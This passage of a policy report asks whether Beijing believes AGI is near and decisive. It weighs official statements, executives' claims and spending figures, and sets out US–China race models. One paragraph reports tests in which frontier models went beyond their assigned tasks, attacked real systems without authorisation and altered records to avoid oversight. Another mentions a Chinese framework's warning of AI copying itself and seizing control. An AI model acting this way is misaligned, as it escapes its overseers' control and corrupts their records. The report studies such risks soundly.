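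The clearest example is at BIGAI, where the state supports a director, Song-Chun Zhu, who openly aims at AGI and thinks that most companies are going about it the wrong way. Zhu left a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, to pursue AGI by methods inspired by the brain. His team built Tong Tong, a simulated child who started in a small room. They gradually gave her a flat, a family, a kindergarten and a town, so that she had to learn physical tasks and then social ones. In an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu calls her the first AGI agent. She can do household chores and follow up clues, but this is nowhere near most human cognitive work, so she is not AGI by the usual definition.

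Beijing's support for embodied AI is still ambiguous evidence that it believes in AGI. China has many factories and an ageing population, so it would want better robots even if nobody there did. Counting the whole robotics budget as AGI spending would greatly exaggerate China's AGI programme, but counting only spending on language models would miss some of it.

Most of this evidence is consistent. The Chinese state funds AGI research without committing to one route, and puts far more political effort into diffusion. Jamestown and the CSET researchers have shown that China has an AGI programme, but not that its main aim is to reach AGI first, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of a race requires.

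### Company leaders and researchers

China's company leaders are much more direct about AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English letters, so the translation dispute does not apply. Yang Zhilin says he named his company Moonshot after his ambition to reach AGI. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, says the company was founded to find out what AGI ultimately is. Eddie Wu of Alibaba said in a September 2025 speech that the industry regards AGI as a certainty, and he described it as a starting point for artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself.

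Jamestown takes Wu's speech as a sign that the party-state now thinks AGI is attainable and necessary. This assumes he was speaking for the government, but he also had a commercial reason to say it, because Alibaba sells the computing power that customers would need in the future he described. Costigan thinks officials allow such talk but have made clear that chasing AGI should not become China's only approach to AI. In early 2026, Premier Li Qiang's officials invited Yan Junjie, whose company MiniMax is also working towards AGI, to a meeting. The invitation shows that a founder can try to build AGI without losing official favour, but not that Li shares that ambition.

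Chan also finds that Chinese executives don't give the very short timelines for AGI that are common in the United States. A senior DeepSeek researcher warned in 2025 that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that year that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five. Chinese executives also seem less worried about coming second. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua in early 2026 that once someone has proved a technical path, Chinese teams can quickly replicate it and sometimes do better, pointing to electric vehicles and manufacturing. People who believe this can expect AGI and still see little reason to hurry.

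In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia were less sceptical than those who took it in North America. They gave it a 50 per cent chance within 30 years, or by about 2046, compared with 74 years, or about 2090, for the North American graduates. But the Asian group included graduates from outside China, and some of them were probably working in American laboratories. Above all, the survey took place six years before ChatGPT, so we can't infer from it what Chinese researchers believe now.

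Individual researchers' views are easier to find than newer regional figures, and they vary. The Tsinghua essay put AGI ten to twenty years away. Zhu thinks most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is more worried about what superintelligence would do. He argues that safety should come first in *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose headline ends "Better slow than sorry". China Daily, a state newspaper, published this argument for caution but added that the views were not necessarily its own.

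### Hostile use and lost control

AI's dangers were a prominent theme in China's official statements in 2026. On 17 July Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which also hosted a high-level meeting on global AI governance. CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) presents the speech as a set of Chinese proposals for dealing with AI's opportunities and governance problems. On 19 July the state news agency published a commentary with a headline about strengthening awareness of risk and keeping AI "safe and controllable". Officials use that phrase for many things, including foreign software that China can't inspect, so it does not show that Xi fears AI escaping human control. Xi also objected in his speech to stretching the idea of national security, a common Chinese complaint about American technology controls.

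The most detailed official account of AI's dangers came on 13 September, in an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In the opening, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena of rivalry between major powers. He was not, however, describing AGI or a contest with a single winner.

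Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* lists six AI risks that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, described in an article. Chen wrote that hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which he considered a direct threat to China's political system. He warned that AI makes cyberattacks easier and cheaper, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and that foreign spies use AI to gather secrets. He accused unnamed countries of using national security as a pretext for restricting technology. He also thought that AI was developing faster than the law and transforming warfare.

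In five of these, the danger comes from foreign governments, spies, criminals or careless users. The exception is AI developing faster than the law, where Chen's concerns were opaque algorithms, bias and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for automated decisions. He also feared that outsiders could remotely take over open-source AI agents, which can operate a user's computer. He did not list AI escaping everyone's control as a risk. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) similarly concludes that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

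Chen runs an intelligence service and his job is to worry about foreign enemies, so his silence about losing control of AI is weak evidence of what the rest of the government thinks. His ministry had published a similar list in November 2023, which included data theft, cyberattack, and economic and military risks, according to Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). To address his concerns, Chen wanted a platform to monitor AI risks, faster legislation, and more research into the chips and software that China buys abroad, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He wants China to catch up in chips despite his fears about AI, so he seems to consider falling behind a danger too.

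Other Chinese bodies do discuss loss of control. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which experts drew up under the Cyberspace Administration of China, is the main official catalogue of AI risks. The first version, published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles, and version 3.0 followed in 2026. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, told reporters that AI posed five kinds of security risk. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) lists "loss of control", "agents" and "permissions" among its keywords.

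By October the concern had become more concrete. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance at the AI institute of a state think tank, wrote that some frontier models had gone beyond their assigned tasks during tests, broken into real systems and altered records to avoid oversight. When her institute ran tests to reproduce this, under certain conditions some models attacked real systems without authorisation. She thought these incidents did not show that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious, but she argued that there was limited time to act before the risk spread widely.

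Hu wanted safety to keep up with AI progress without slowing it down. She proposed independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, human confirmation before an AI moves money or operates industrial equipment, and ways to halt a system and withdraw its permissions. She also wanted countries to try joint evaluations. Her proposals overlap with the promises American companies made in the White House accord, and neither limits how capable a model may be.

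Chinese scientists have joined foreign colleagues in more urgent warnings. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants signed a statement warning that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They also called on governments to work together against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse, which are dangers from people using AI rather than from AI acting on its own.

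Chinese officials and state media were less receptive to the American calls to slow down that came out the same weekend as Chen's article. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports that the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay on slowing frontier AI development a "Cold War manual" aimed at China. Amodei had also asked Washington to tighten chip controls, so an editor who shared his fear of AI could still have objected to the essay.

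## How to infer what a state believes about AGI

Analysts who disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI have mostly read the same plans and seen the same spending figures, but they differ over what this evidence implies about leaders' beliefs, which nobody outside can observe. Leaders' words are a poor guide because a president can announce that whoever wins AI wins without committing himself to a date or a budget. Spending is harder to fake, but it depends on what a country can afford and what others will sell it, as well as on what its leaders expect.

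### A test for any piece of evidence

To judge a piece of evidence, an analyst can ask how much more likely the evidence is if the state believes that AGI is near and decisive than if it doesn't. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. The analyst multiplies the odds that the state holds the belief by this ratio, so even dramatic evidence leaves the odds unchanged if its ratio is one.

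In a hypothetical case, an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state believes AGI is near and will be decisive, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The state then publishes a long-term plan that barely mentions AGI. The analyst puts the probability of such a plan at 0.5 if the state holds this belief, since it may keep quiet about it, and 0.9 if it doesn't. The odds fall to 0.25 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.14, which is a 12 per cent chance. Later a leak reveals one huge training project run by the state. The analyst puts the probability of such a discovery at 0.5 if the state holds the belief and 0.05 if it doesn't, so the odds rise tenfold to about 1.4, which is a chance of about 58 per cent.

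The best evidence that a state believes in AGI is an expensive action that is hard to explain by any other motive. The training project is strong evidence because few doubters would pay for it. A national network of data centres might cost more, but it is weaker evidence because a doubter could want it for running ordinary applications. Silence about AGI is only weak evidence of doubt, since many believers would also be silent.

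Analysts can still disagree after applying the test. Two who start at 5 and 50 per cent, and accept all the other numbers, end at about 23 and 85 per cent. The result will also be wrong if an analyst counts the same evidence more than once. Ten provinces that copy a phrase from a national plan are much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. And the states that "don't believe" are a mixed group, since some may expect AGI soon but think it easy to copy.

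### What the spending figures count

The United States is spending roughly four, six or seven times as much as China on AI in 2026, depending on what one counts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up all the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have planned for the year, including Amazon's warehouses. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* counts only spending on AI infrastructure, by 13 Chinese cloud companies, telecoms firms, AI labs and data-centre operators. A team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, also includes the cost of training and running models, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

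Results vary even more across other measures. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports private investment in AI, and 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimates of data-centre capacity.

| What the figure counts | China | United States | China as share of US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending by four large technology companies, 2026 | about $100bn | $720–740bn | about 14% | 聯合新聞網; Fitzgerald |
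| AI infrastructure at 13 Chinese companies; US data-centre investment, 2026 | $139bn | about $800bn | 15–20% | Rhodium Group |
| AI spending including training and running models, 2026 | $220bn | $840bn | about 26% | The Korea Times |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4bn | $285.9bn | about 4% | Stan |
| Data-centre capacity | over 24 GW | about 56 GW by end of 2026 | about 43% | 聯合新聞網 |

None of these figures measures how much advanced compute each country devotes to training frontier models, which matters most here. The capacity figures overstate China's compute, because domestic chips do only 10 to 30 per cent as much computing per unit of power as imported ones, according to Goldman Sachs estimates. Goldman Sachs also estimates that the capital cost of a unit of computing is two to four times as high with domestic chips. On the other hand, counts of data centres inside China leave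 out some of the most important hardware. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the Shanghai AI conference, says that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on advanced Nvidia chips that companies reach through partners abroad.

Figures for state funding are worse evidence of what a state believes. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, puts China's national venture capital guidance fund at about 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion), but that is its total size rather than a yearly budget, and it also covers chips and advanced manufacturing. MEXC says that state-linked investors joined more than 140 AI deals in 2025, up from about ten a year before 2018. That increase isn't clear evidence of official enthusiasm, because the state may have been filling a gap left by private money. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble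 Is Also Industrial Policy*, the share of Chinese venture fundraising that went to dollar funds fell from almost 14 per cent in 2021 to barely 1 per cent by early 2025, and Beijing's crackdown on technology companies made the shortage of private money worse.

Washington's support is harder to add up because much of it comes as permits, purchases and favourable rules. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* mentions one direct investment, the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. Rhodium Group expects further Chinese state investment to favour chips over frontier labs. Either government would want a domestic chip industry whether or not it believed in AGI, so these investments are weak evidence of what either believes.

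### How chip controls hide a believer

Low Chinese spending would be strong evidence against belief in AGI if Chinese companies could buy any chips they wanted, but export controls weaken that evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent estimate that China believes in AGI. Without controls, a state that believes in AGI might have a 10 per cent chance of spending as little as China does, and a state that doubts it an 80 per cent chance. Low spending would then cut the analyst's estimate to about 3 per cent. With controls, those chances might be 80 per cent for the believer and 95 per cent for the doubter, so the same spending would cut the estimate only to about 17 per cent.

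An analyst who infers beliefs from capital spending could easily mistake a chip shortage for fading interest in AI. Tencent's capital spending drifted down during 2025, and Rhodium Group attributes the decline to difficulty in obtaining chips. Supplies then improved, as Chinese factories made more chips and access to Nvidia's H200 eased. In the third quarter of 2026 Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Demand for AI was also growing, so the chips may not explain the whole increase, but supply and demand together could explain it without any change in what Tencent's managers believed about AGI.

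The opposite mistake is possible in 2027. In November 2026 Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips abroad. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Zhipu (Z.AI) is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot has warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. If Chinese frontier models are delayed in 2027, the delay will be poor evidence that anyone in China has lost interest in them, because the chip restrictions could also explain it.

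Money is a second constraint. Liang Wenfeng has called AGI DeepSeek's destination, but Stan quotes him as saying "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". Someone who looked only at DeepSeek's budget might think he doubted AGI. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks finance will probably constrain China more than chips do in the long run.

Comparing companies' spending with their revenue partly corrects for differences in size. Jefferies, an investment bank, calculated that over four quarters Chinese cloud companies' capital spending was 111 per cent of their cloud revenue, compared with 119 per cent for their American peers. In the second quarter of 2026, capital spending was 25 per cent of total sales for the Chinese companies and 33 per cent for the American ones. Tencent and Google each put roughly 40 per cent of their third-quarter revenue into AI infrastructure,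 though Alibaba's capital spending was only about 19 per cent of its revenue. Relative to their size, China's big companies are spending nearly as much as America's. Much of the absolute gap reflects China's smaller businesses and scarcer chips, so the gap is weak evidence that people in China expect less from AI.

Export controls can also make a state that doubts AGI look like one that believes in it. A government that loses access to foreign chips has reason to spend heavily on making its own, and outside observers can mistake this for preparation for AGI.

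Choices that Beijing makes for itself are better evidence because a lack of chips can't explain them. The most useful one so far is its decision to limit imports of H200s that Washington was willing to sell. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance was giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget, partly because Beijing had called for it. A government that expected decisive AGI within two or three years would probably have taken every good chip it could get, while one that expected it in 2040 might well accept slower progress on models now in return for a stronger chip industry later. The import limits are therefore decent evidence that Beijing doesn't expect AGI soon, but much weaker evidence about whether it thinks AGI would be decisive.

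### What American spending shows

The converse problem arises with the United States, where private companies supply most of the money. Their investors need only believe that AI will be profitable. Caixin Global's *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) attributes the American boom partly to "animal spirits", with investors willing to fund enormous losses on the promise of future breakthroughs. Some of these investors may be betting on AGI, but others are betting on cloud computing, which is already in demand. Google's cloud revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier.

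The stock market's reaction to those results suggests that many shareholders are thinking about ordinary returns. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value in a day, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) linked the fall to worries about the cost of AI investment. If the market fell much further, American spending on data centres would probably shrink, even if officials in Washington hadn't changed their beliefs about AGI.

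To infer what Washington believes, analysts should look for things that only the government would do. It might take over a lab, reserve a large share of the country's chips for one training project, or spend federal money on models with no expected commercial return. Officials who believe in AGI might do none of this if they were content to let companies race for them, so its absence is only weak evidence of doubt about AGI. Washington's approval of Nvidia's H200 chip sales to China is stronger evidence.

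### Plans, secrecy, chips and armies

Planning documents are usually weak evidence of whether a state expects AGI soon. China's AI Plus plan sets targets for adoption, which would suit a state that doubted AGI was near, but also one that expected it and wanted revenue and data while research continued. A plan would be more informative if it set a date for AGI, named an organisation responsible for it and attached a budget. Warnings against overbuilding can also be evidence of doubt. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that an official party publication warned in November about data centres without enough demand. A state that expected AGI soon would worry less about idle capacity, because training could use it. But the warning is only modest evidence, since many of the idle centres may have chips that are no use for training a frontier model.

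Secrecy is ambiguous evidence of what a government believes about AGI, because governments keep many kinds of secrets. A government that restricts researchers' foreign travel may fear that they will reveal a path to AGI, but it may also fear poaching, arrest abroad or the loss of ordinary trade secrets. The restrictions would be stronger evidence of concern about AGI if they covered only people who worked on frontier training and came with tight security around the models.

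Open-weight releases are stronger evidence. A state that thought a few months' lead in AI would be decisive should not want its companies to give their best models to everyone, including the rival. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, argues that Beijing implicitly rejects that idea by promoting openness. But a country that is behind has less to lose from openness, and gains customers from it. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones, though lab leaders at the Shanghai conference said they were under no pressure to close their models.

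The concentration of chips is among the best indicators of belief in AGI, because export controls limit how many chips China has but not how Beijing divides them. A state that believes in AGI but has few chips should want to pool them. The main Chinese companies hold their capacity separately. SemiAnalysis expects ByteDance, which owns TikTok, to have about 5.3 gigawatts of capacity in China by the end of 2026, Alibaba 3.9 and Tencent 2.4. Much of this presumably runs video, shopping and advertising. The Wire China finds no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI. *Comprehensive up to date resources*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that Xi invokes the mobilisation behind China's first nuclear weapons and satellite only in the abstract.

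Military procurement is mostly weak evidence of what a state believes about AGI, because armies want AI for drones, intelligence and logistics whatever they think of AGI. Military use of a civilian supercomputer is weak evidence too. Wuhan's supercomputing centre, for example, serves national defence, but also aerospace and genome sequencing (Hannas, Chang and Chou, *Wuhan's AI Development*, 2025). It would be much stronger evidence if a general staff paid to train its own frontier model, or changed its war plans because it expected a rival to have AGI by a certain year.

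### Hidden projects and familiar assumptions

Concealment makes a failed search less informative, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a discovery. In the invented example, suppose the analyst searches for a training project and finds nothing. With the same probabilities, the chance that the state believes in AGI falls from 12 per cent to about 7. If states hide such projects well enough to halve the chance of discovery, whether or not they believe in AGI, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to about 10 per cent. A discovery would still multiply the odds by ten.

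Analysts have missed Chinese projects that were not secret. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, tried to build a warning system for Chinese work on general AI. They wrote that indicators exist for weapons of mass destruction, but nobody had a ready list of them for general AI because experts disagree on the goal and there is no precedent. They also admitted that they had overlooked Wuhan, where they had dismissed a $10.2 million brain-mapping grant to a scientist as an outlier and missed the 2021 opening of the city's AI computing centre.

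The same project shows how people looking for AGI programmes can read too much into ordinary AI work. The team found no thriving AGI programme at Xiamen University, but still concluded that the university was moving towards AGI. Some of the evidence was specific, such as papers and slides about AGI. But much of it, including research on machine vision and partnerships with Baidu and Tencent, would probably turn up at any large Chinese university with an AI institute, so by the likelihood test it should have had little effect on the team's conclusion.

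Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. American Affairs argues that Americans almost all expect AGI to come from ever larger language models, while Chinese researchers are divided. An American who looks only for an enormous data centre might overlook Wuhan. According to Hannas and colleagues, state-backed groups there are putting AI into the city's industries and building a simulator of its social life, hoping that AI will reach AGI by interacting with the real world. As of September 2024, the city's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops, probably equal to only a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. Either these groups have found a route to AGI that needs unusually little computing power, or their programme is much less serious than its name suggests, and the number of chips isn't enough to tell which.

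An American who hears a Chinese executive say "AGI" may wrongly assume that the executive expects the AI race to have a single winner. Graylin reports that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

Selective translation makes this worse. The CSET researchers now argue that 通用人工智能 means the same as AGI, but in 2022 Hannas and colleagues preferred "general AI", because the hundreds of documents they had examined used the term for broadly capable AI, whether less able than a human, equally able or more so. Chinese usage may have changed after ChatGPT, or the researchers may have changed their minds after reading more. A reader who saw only one of these translations would get a different idea of what Beijing wants than a reader who saw only the other. Hannas and colleagues also argued in 2022 that when China's 2017 plan sought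 a "first mover advantage" in AI, this implied a lead that would keep growing as AI built better AI. But the Chinese phrase, 先发优势, could equally describe an early lead in an industry such as batteries, so the phrase alone doesn't show that the plan meant this.

### What would separate the readings of Beijing

The Jamestown Foundation thinks AGI is a top priority for the party, Chan thinks the government isn't racing to it, and CSET thinks China is pursuing AGI by several routes while it spreads existing AI. A fourth possibility is that Beijing would race if it had the chips. These readings predict different things:

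- **Allocation of new chips.** Triolo expects the government to help decide who gets the output of China's expanding chip factories. If Beijing wants to race, one or two frontier training projects should get a large share. If Chan is right, most of the chips should go to many companies and to running applications. If CSET is right, robotics and brain-inspired research should also do well.
- **Response to foreign chips.** If Washington offered better chips and Beijing let frontier labs buy all they could, the view that it had only lacked the means would gain a lot of support. Another import limit would count against it.
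- **Control of the labs.** DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, which could be the start of a national project or simply support for a famous company. An order to merge rival labs' staff and chips would be very hard to explain unless Beijing wanted to race.
- **Access to the best models.** A ban on releasing only the most capable models, even to friendly countries, would suggest that Beijing had come to value a lead. A narrow ban on models that help with cyberattacks would not.
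- **Money without customers.** State funds that paid for large training runs with no commercial plan would favour Jamestown's reading. More subsidies for factories that adopt AI would favour Chan's.
- **Reaction to an American breakthrough.** If an American lab showed that its AI could do most AI research, a government that thought AGI decisive should change its budget and chip allocation within months. A government that expected to copy the result would put its effort into obtaining the method.

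## What race models predict when rivals value the prize differently

Economists and political scientists use simple mathematical models to work out how hard the United States and China would race, given what each believes about AGI. The models leave out almost everything about the two countries, but they let an analyst change one belief at a time and see how that affects the race.

### A contest for one prize

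In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, two sides spend effort to win a prize, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Nobody gets their effort back. If side 1 values the prize at V1 and the sides spend x1 and x2, side 1 expects to gain

V1 × x1/(x1 + x2) − x1.

Side 1 should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by only one unit. Side 2 does the same with its own value, V2. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its effort alone, side 1 spends

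x1 = V1²V2/(V1 + V2)²,

and side 2's effort is the same formula with V1 and V2 swapped.

If both sides value the prize at 100, each spends 100³/200² = 25. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. They would have the same chances if each spent 1, but then either could gain by spending more.

If side 2 is instead a doubter that values the prize at 25, and both sides know this, the believer spends 100² × 25/125² = 16 and the doubter spends 4. The believer wins 80 per cent of the time, and total effort falls from 50 to 20. The doubter tries less because it values the prize less, so the believer needs less effort to stay ahead.

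The believer would also spend 16 against a fanatic that valued the prize at 400. The fanatic would spend 64, so a little more effort from the believer would hardly change the odds. The believer tries hardest against a rival that values the prize exactly as much as it does. So a government that discovers its rival values the prize more than it thought may try harder if the rival had seemed half-hearted, or less hard if the two had seemed to value the prize equally.

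The value a state places on the prize combines several beliefs, including how much AGI will be worth and when it will arrive. A state that expects AGI to arrive in 28 years and be worth 100, and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, values it at about 25 today. A state that expects AGI very soon but thinks it will be worth only 25 places about the same value on the prize, although it would react less to a sudden breakthrough.

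A believer can also look like a doubter if effort costs it more. If side 2 values the prize at 100 but pays four times as much for each unit of effort, it buys 4 units, as the doubter did. But those 4 units cost it 16, the same amount side 1 spends, so an analyst would have to compare spending rather than compute to tell side 2 from a doubter. Goldman Sachs estimates that computing costs two to four times as much with Chinese chips, which makes this case a realistic possibility.

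### When one side misjudges the other

So far, each side has known how much the other values the prize. Suppose instead that the believer acts on a mistaken estimate of the rival's value, and that the rival sees how much the believer has spent before choosing its own effort. The rival's best reply is √(V2 × x1) − x1, where V2 is what the rival thinks the prize is worth and x1 is what the believer has spent, or zero if x1 is at least as much as V2.

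A believer that wrongly thinks the doubter values the prize at 100 spends 25. The doubter's best reply is √(25 × 25) − 25 = 0, so it gives up. The believer wins for certain and gains 75, compared with 64 in the equilibrium where both sides know the truth. The doubter gains nothing, compared with an expected gain of 1 in that equilibrium. A well-informed believer would also spend 25 if it knew that the doubter would see its spending before deciding.

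This result depends on the doubter seeing the believer's effort. If the believer's programme is secret and the doubter spends 4 anyway, the believer wins 86 per cent of the time and gains about 61, slightly less than it would have gained with a correct estimate. The result also depends on effort being harmless. If each unit of effort raised the risk of a disaster that hurt everyone, both sides could lose a lot from the believer's mistake.

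A believer can make the opposite mistake and take a rival that also values the prize at 100 for a doubter. The believer then spends 16, and the rival responds with √(100 × 16) − 16 = 24. The believer wins only 40 per cent of the time, but because it spends less, its expected gain is 24, just 1 less than if it had judged correctly. The rival's expected gain rises from 25 to 36. A government that cared mainly about its position relative to the rival would regard this as a serious mistake, despite its own small loss.

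The believer could also correct its mistake if it had time. Its best reply to a rival spending 24 is to spend almost 25, so it would raise its effort to nearly what it should have been from the start. Underestimating a rival is therefore harmful mainly when effort is slow to increase. A government can move money quickly, but it may need years to build power stations and chip factories.

### Racing by cutting corners

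Effort in a Tullock contest is wasteful but not dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams try to win by neglecting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out the mathematics of that model. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster happens.

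A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is called enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the closest thing in the model to a belief about how decisive AGI will be. A country that doubted AGI would be decisive would have low enmity even towards a country it detested, as long as it didn't expect losing to harm it much.

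Armstrong and his co-authors compared races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which every team knows every team's capability. In the last case, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so there is a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

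The leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 because it is the highest at which the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. To match the leader's score, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, which would make winning worth only 0.05. Losing is worth the same, because the laggard values a safe victory by the leader at 0.2 and the chance of a safe victory is 0.25. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would do better by reducing its own safety enough to win.

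If maximum capability and enmity are both 1, the formula in Bova and colleagues gives an average chance of disaster, over all possible capabilities, of 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. If enmity is 0.5, the two-team figure falls to 42 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also make the race more dangerous, because teams that learn they are close together have more reason to cut corners.

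All teams have the same enmity in this model, so it doesn't describe a team that believes in AGI racing one that doubts it. But the reasoning about overtaking still works if their enmities differ, and then the leader's choice depends only on the laggard's enmity. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose complete safety if the laggard's enmity is 0.2, however much the leader wants to win. If the laggard believes in AGI and has an enmity of 0.8, a leader with the same lead has to accept a 75 per cent chance of disaster to stay ahead, even if it doubts AGI.

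Mistakes about the laggard then matter far more than in the Tullock contest. If the leader thinks the laggard's enmity is 0.8 when it is really 0.2, the leader accepts a 75 per cent chance of disaster when it could have won with no risk. If the leader makes the opposite mistake, it chooses complete safety, and a laggard that sees this can overtake it with a safety level just below 0.8, but the chance of disaster is then only about 20 per cent. So overestimating how much the laggard wants to win is more dangerous for the world, even though underestimating it does more harm to the leader's chance of winning.

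### Luck, and what happens when capabilities become known

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls how strongly a performance lead affects the chance of winning "decisiveness". This report calls it "sensitivity", because "decisiveness" could be mistaken for the size of the prize. In the paper's formula, a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins half the time if sensitivity is zero, 73 per cent of the time if it is 5, and 98 per cent if it is 20.

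Races with higher sensitivity are usually more dangerous, because a state that cuts corners is more likely to win. When luck matters more, cutting corners adds to the danger without improving the state's chances much. States that are unsure how to build a technology therefore have less reason to be reckless than states that know how and only have to finish first.

The United States and China may also disagree about the race's sensitivity. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers are unsure that current methods lead to AGI, which would make them expect low sensitivity. Someone who thinks that more compute reliably produces more capable AI would expect high sensitivity. In the model, both states have the same estimate, so it doesn't cover the case where one is much more confident than the other.

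Making the states' capabilities public has two opposite effects. If the states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope and the leader has room to be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only when sensitivity is high. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when sensitivity was above 6, and safer when it was below. A race in which states didn't know their own capabilities was always at least as safe as one in which each knew only its own.

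The missile race of the 1950s has been used to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly to catch up. By 1961 Washington knew that it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. This is good evidence that a state can race because it underestimates its own position. But the United States built most of its missiles after learning the truth, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Better information evidently didn't stop the build-up, so American leaders must have had other reasons for it.

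The basic model also leaves out harm that the loser might cause. When Emery-Xu and his colleagues let the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster too, both states took fewer precautions because each gained less from its own care. In another extension, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds less takes fewer precautions, and its more careful rival then does the same. This suggests that one reckless government could make a cautious one more reckless. The extension is the closest any of these models comes to representing different beliefs about danger, although minding a disaster less isn't quite the same as thinking it unlikely.

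### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models how a state that is behind chooses between waiting to learn more and deploying what it already has. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in each period. It can deploy any version of the technology that it knows how to build. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, except that a state at the top level can win safely.

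Suppose, as a simplified case, that a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 15 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Winning scores 0, losing scores −e, where e is the laggard's enmity, and a disaster scores −1. Deploying is better than waiting if 0.15 × e is greater than 0.10 × (1 − e), which is true when e is above 0.4. A laggard that doubted AGI was decisive would therefore wait, while one that thought losing nearly as bad as a disaster would deploy.

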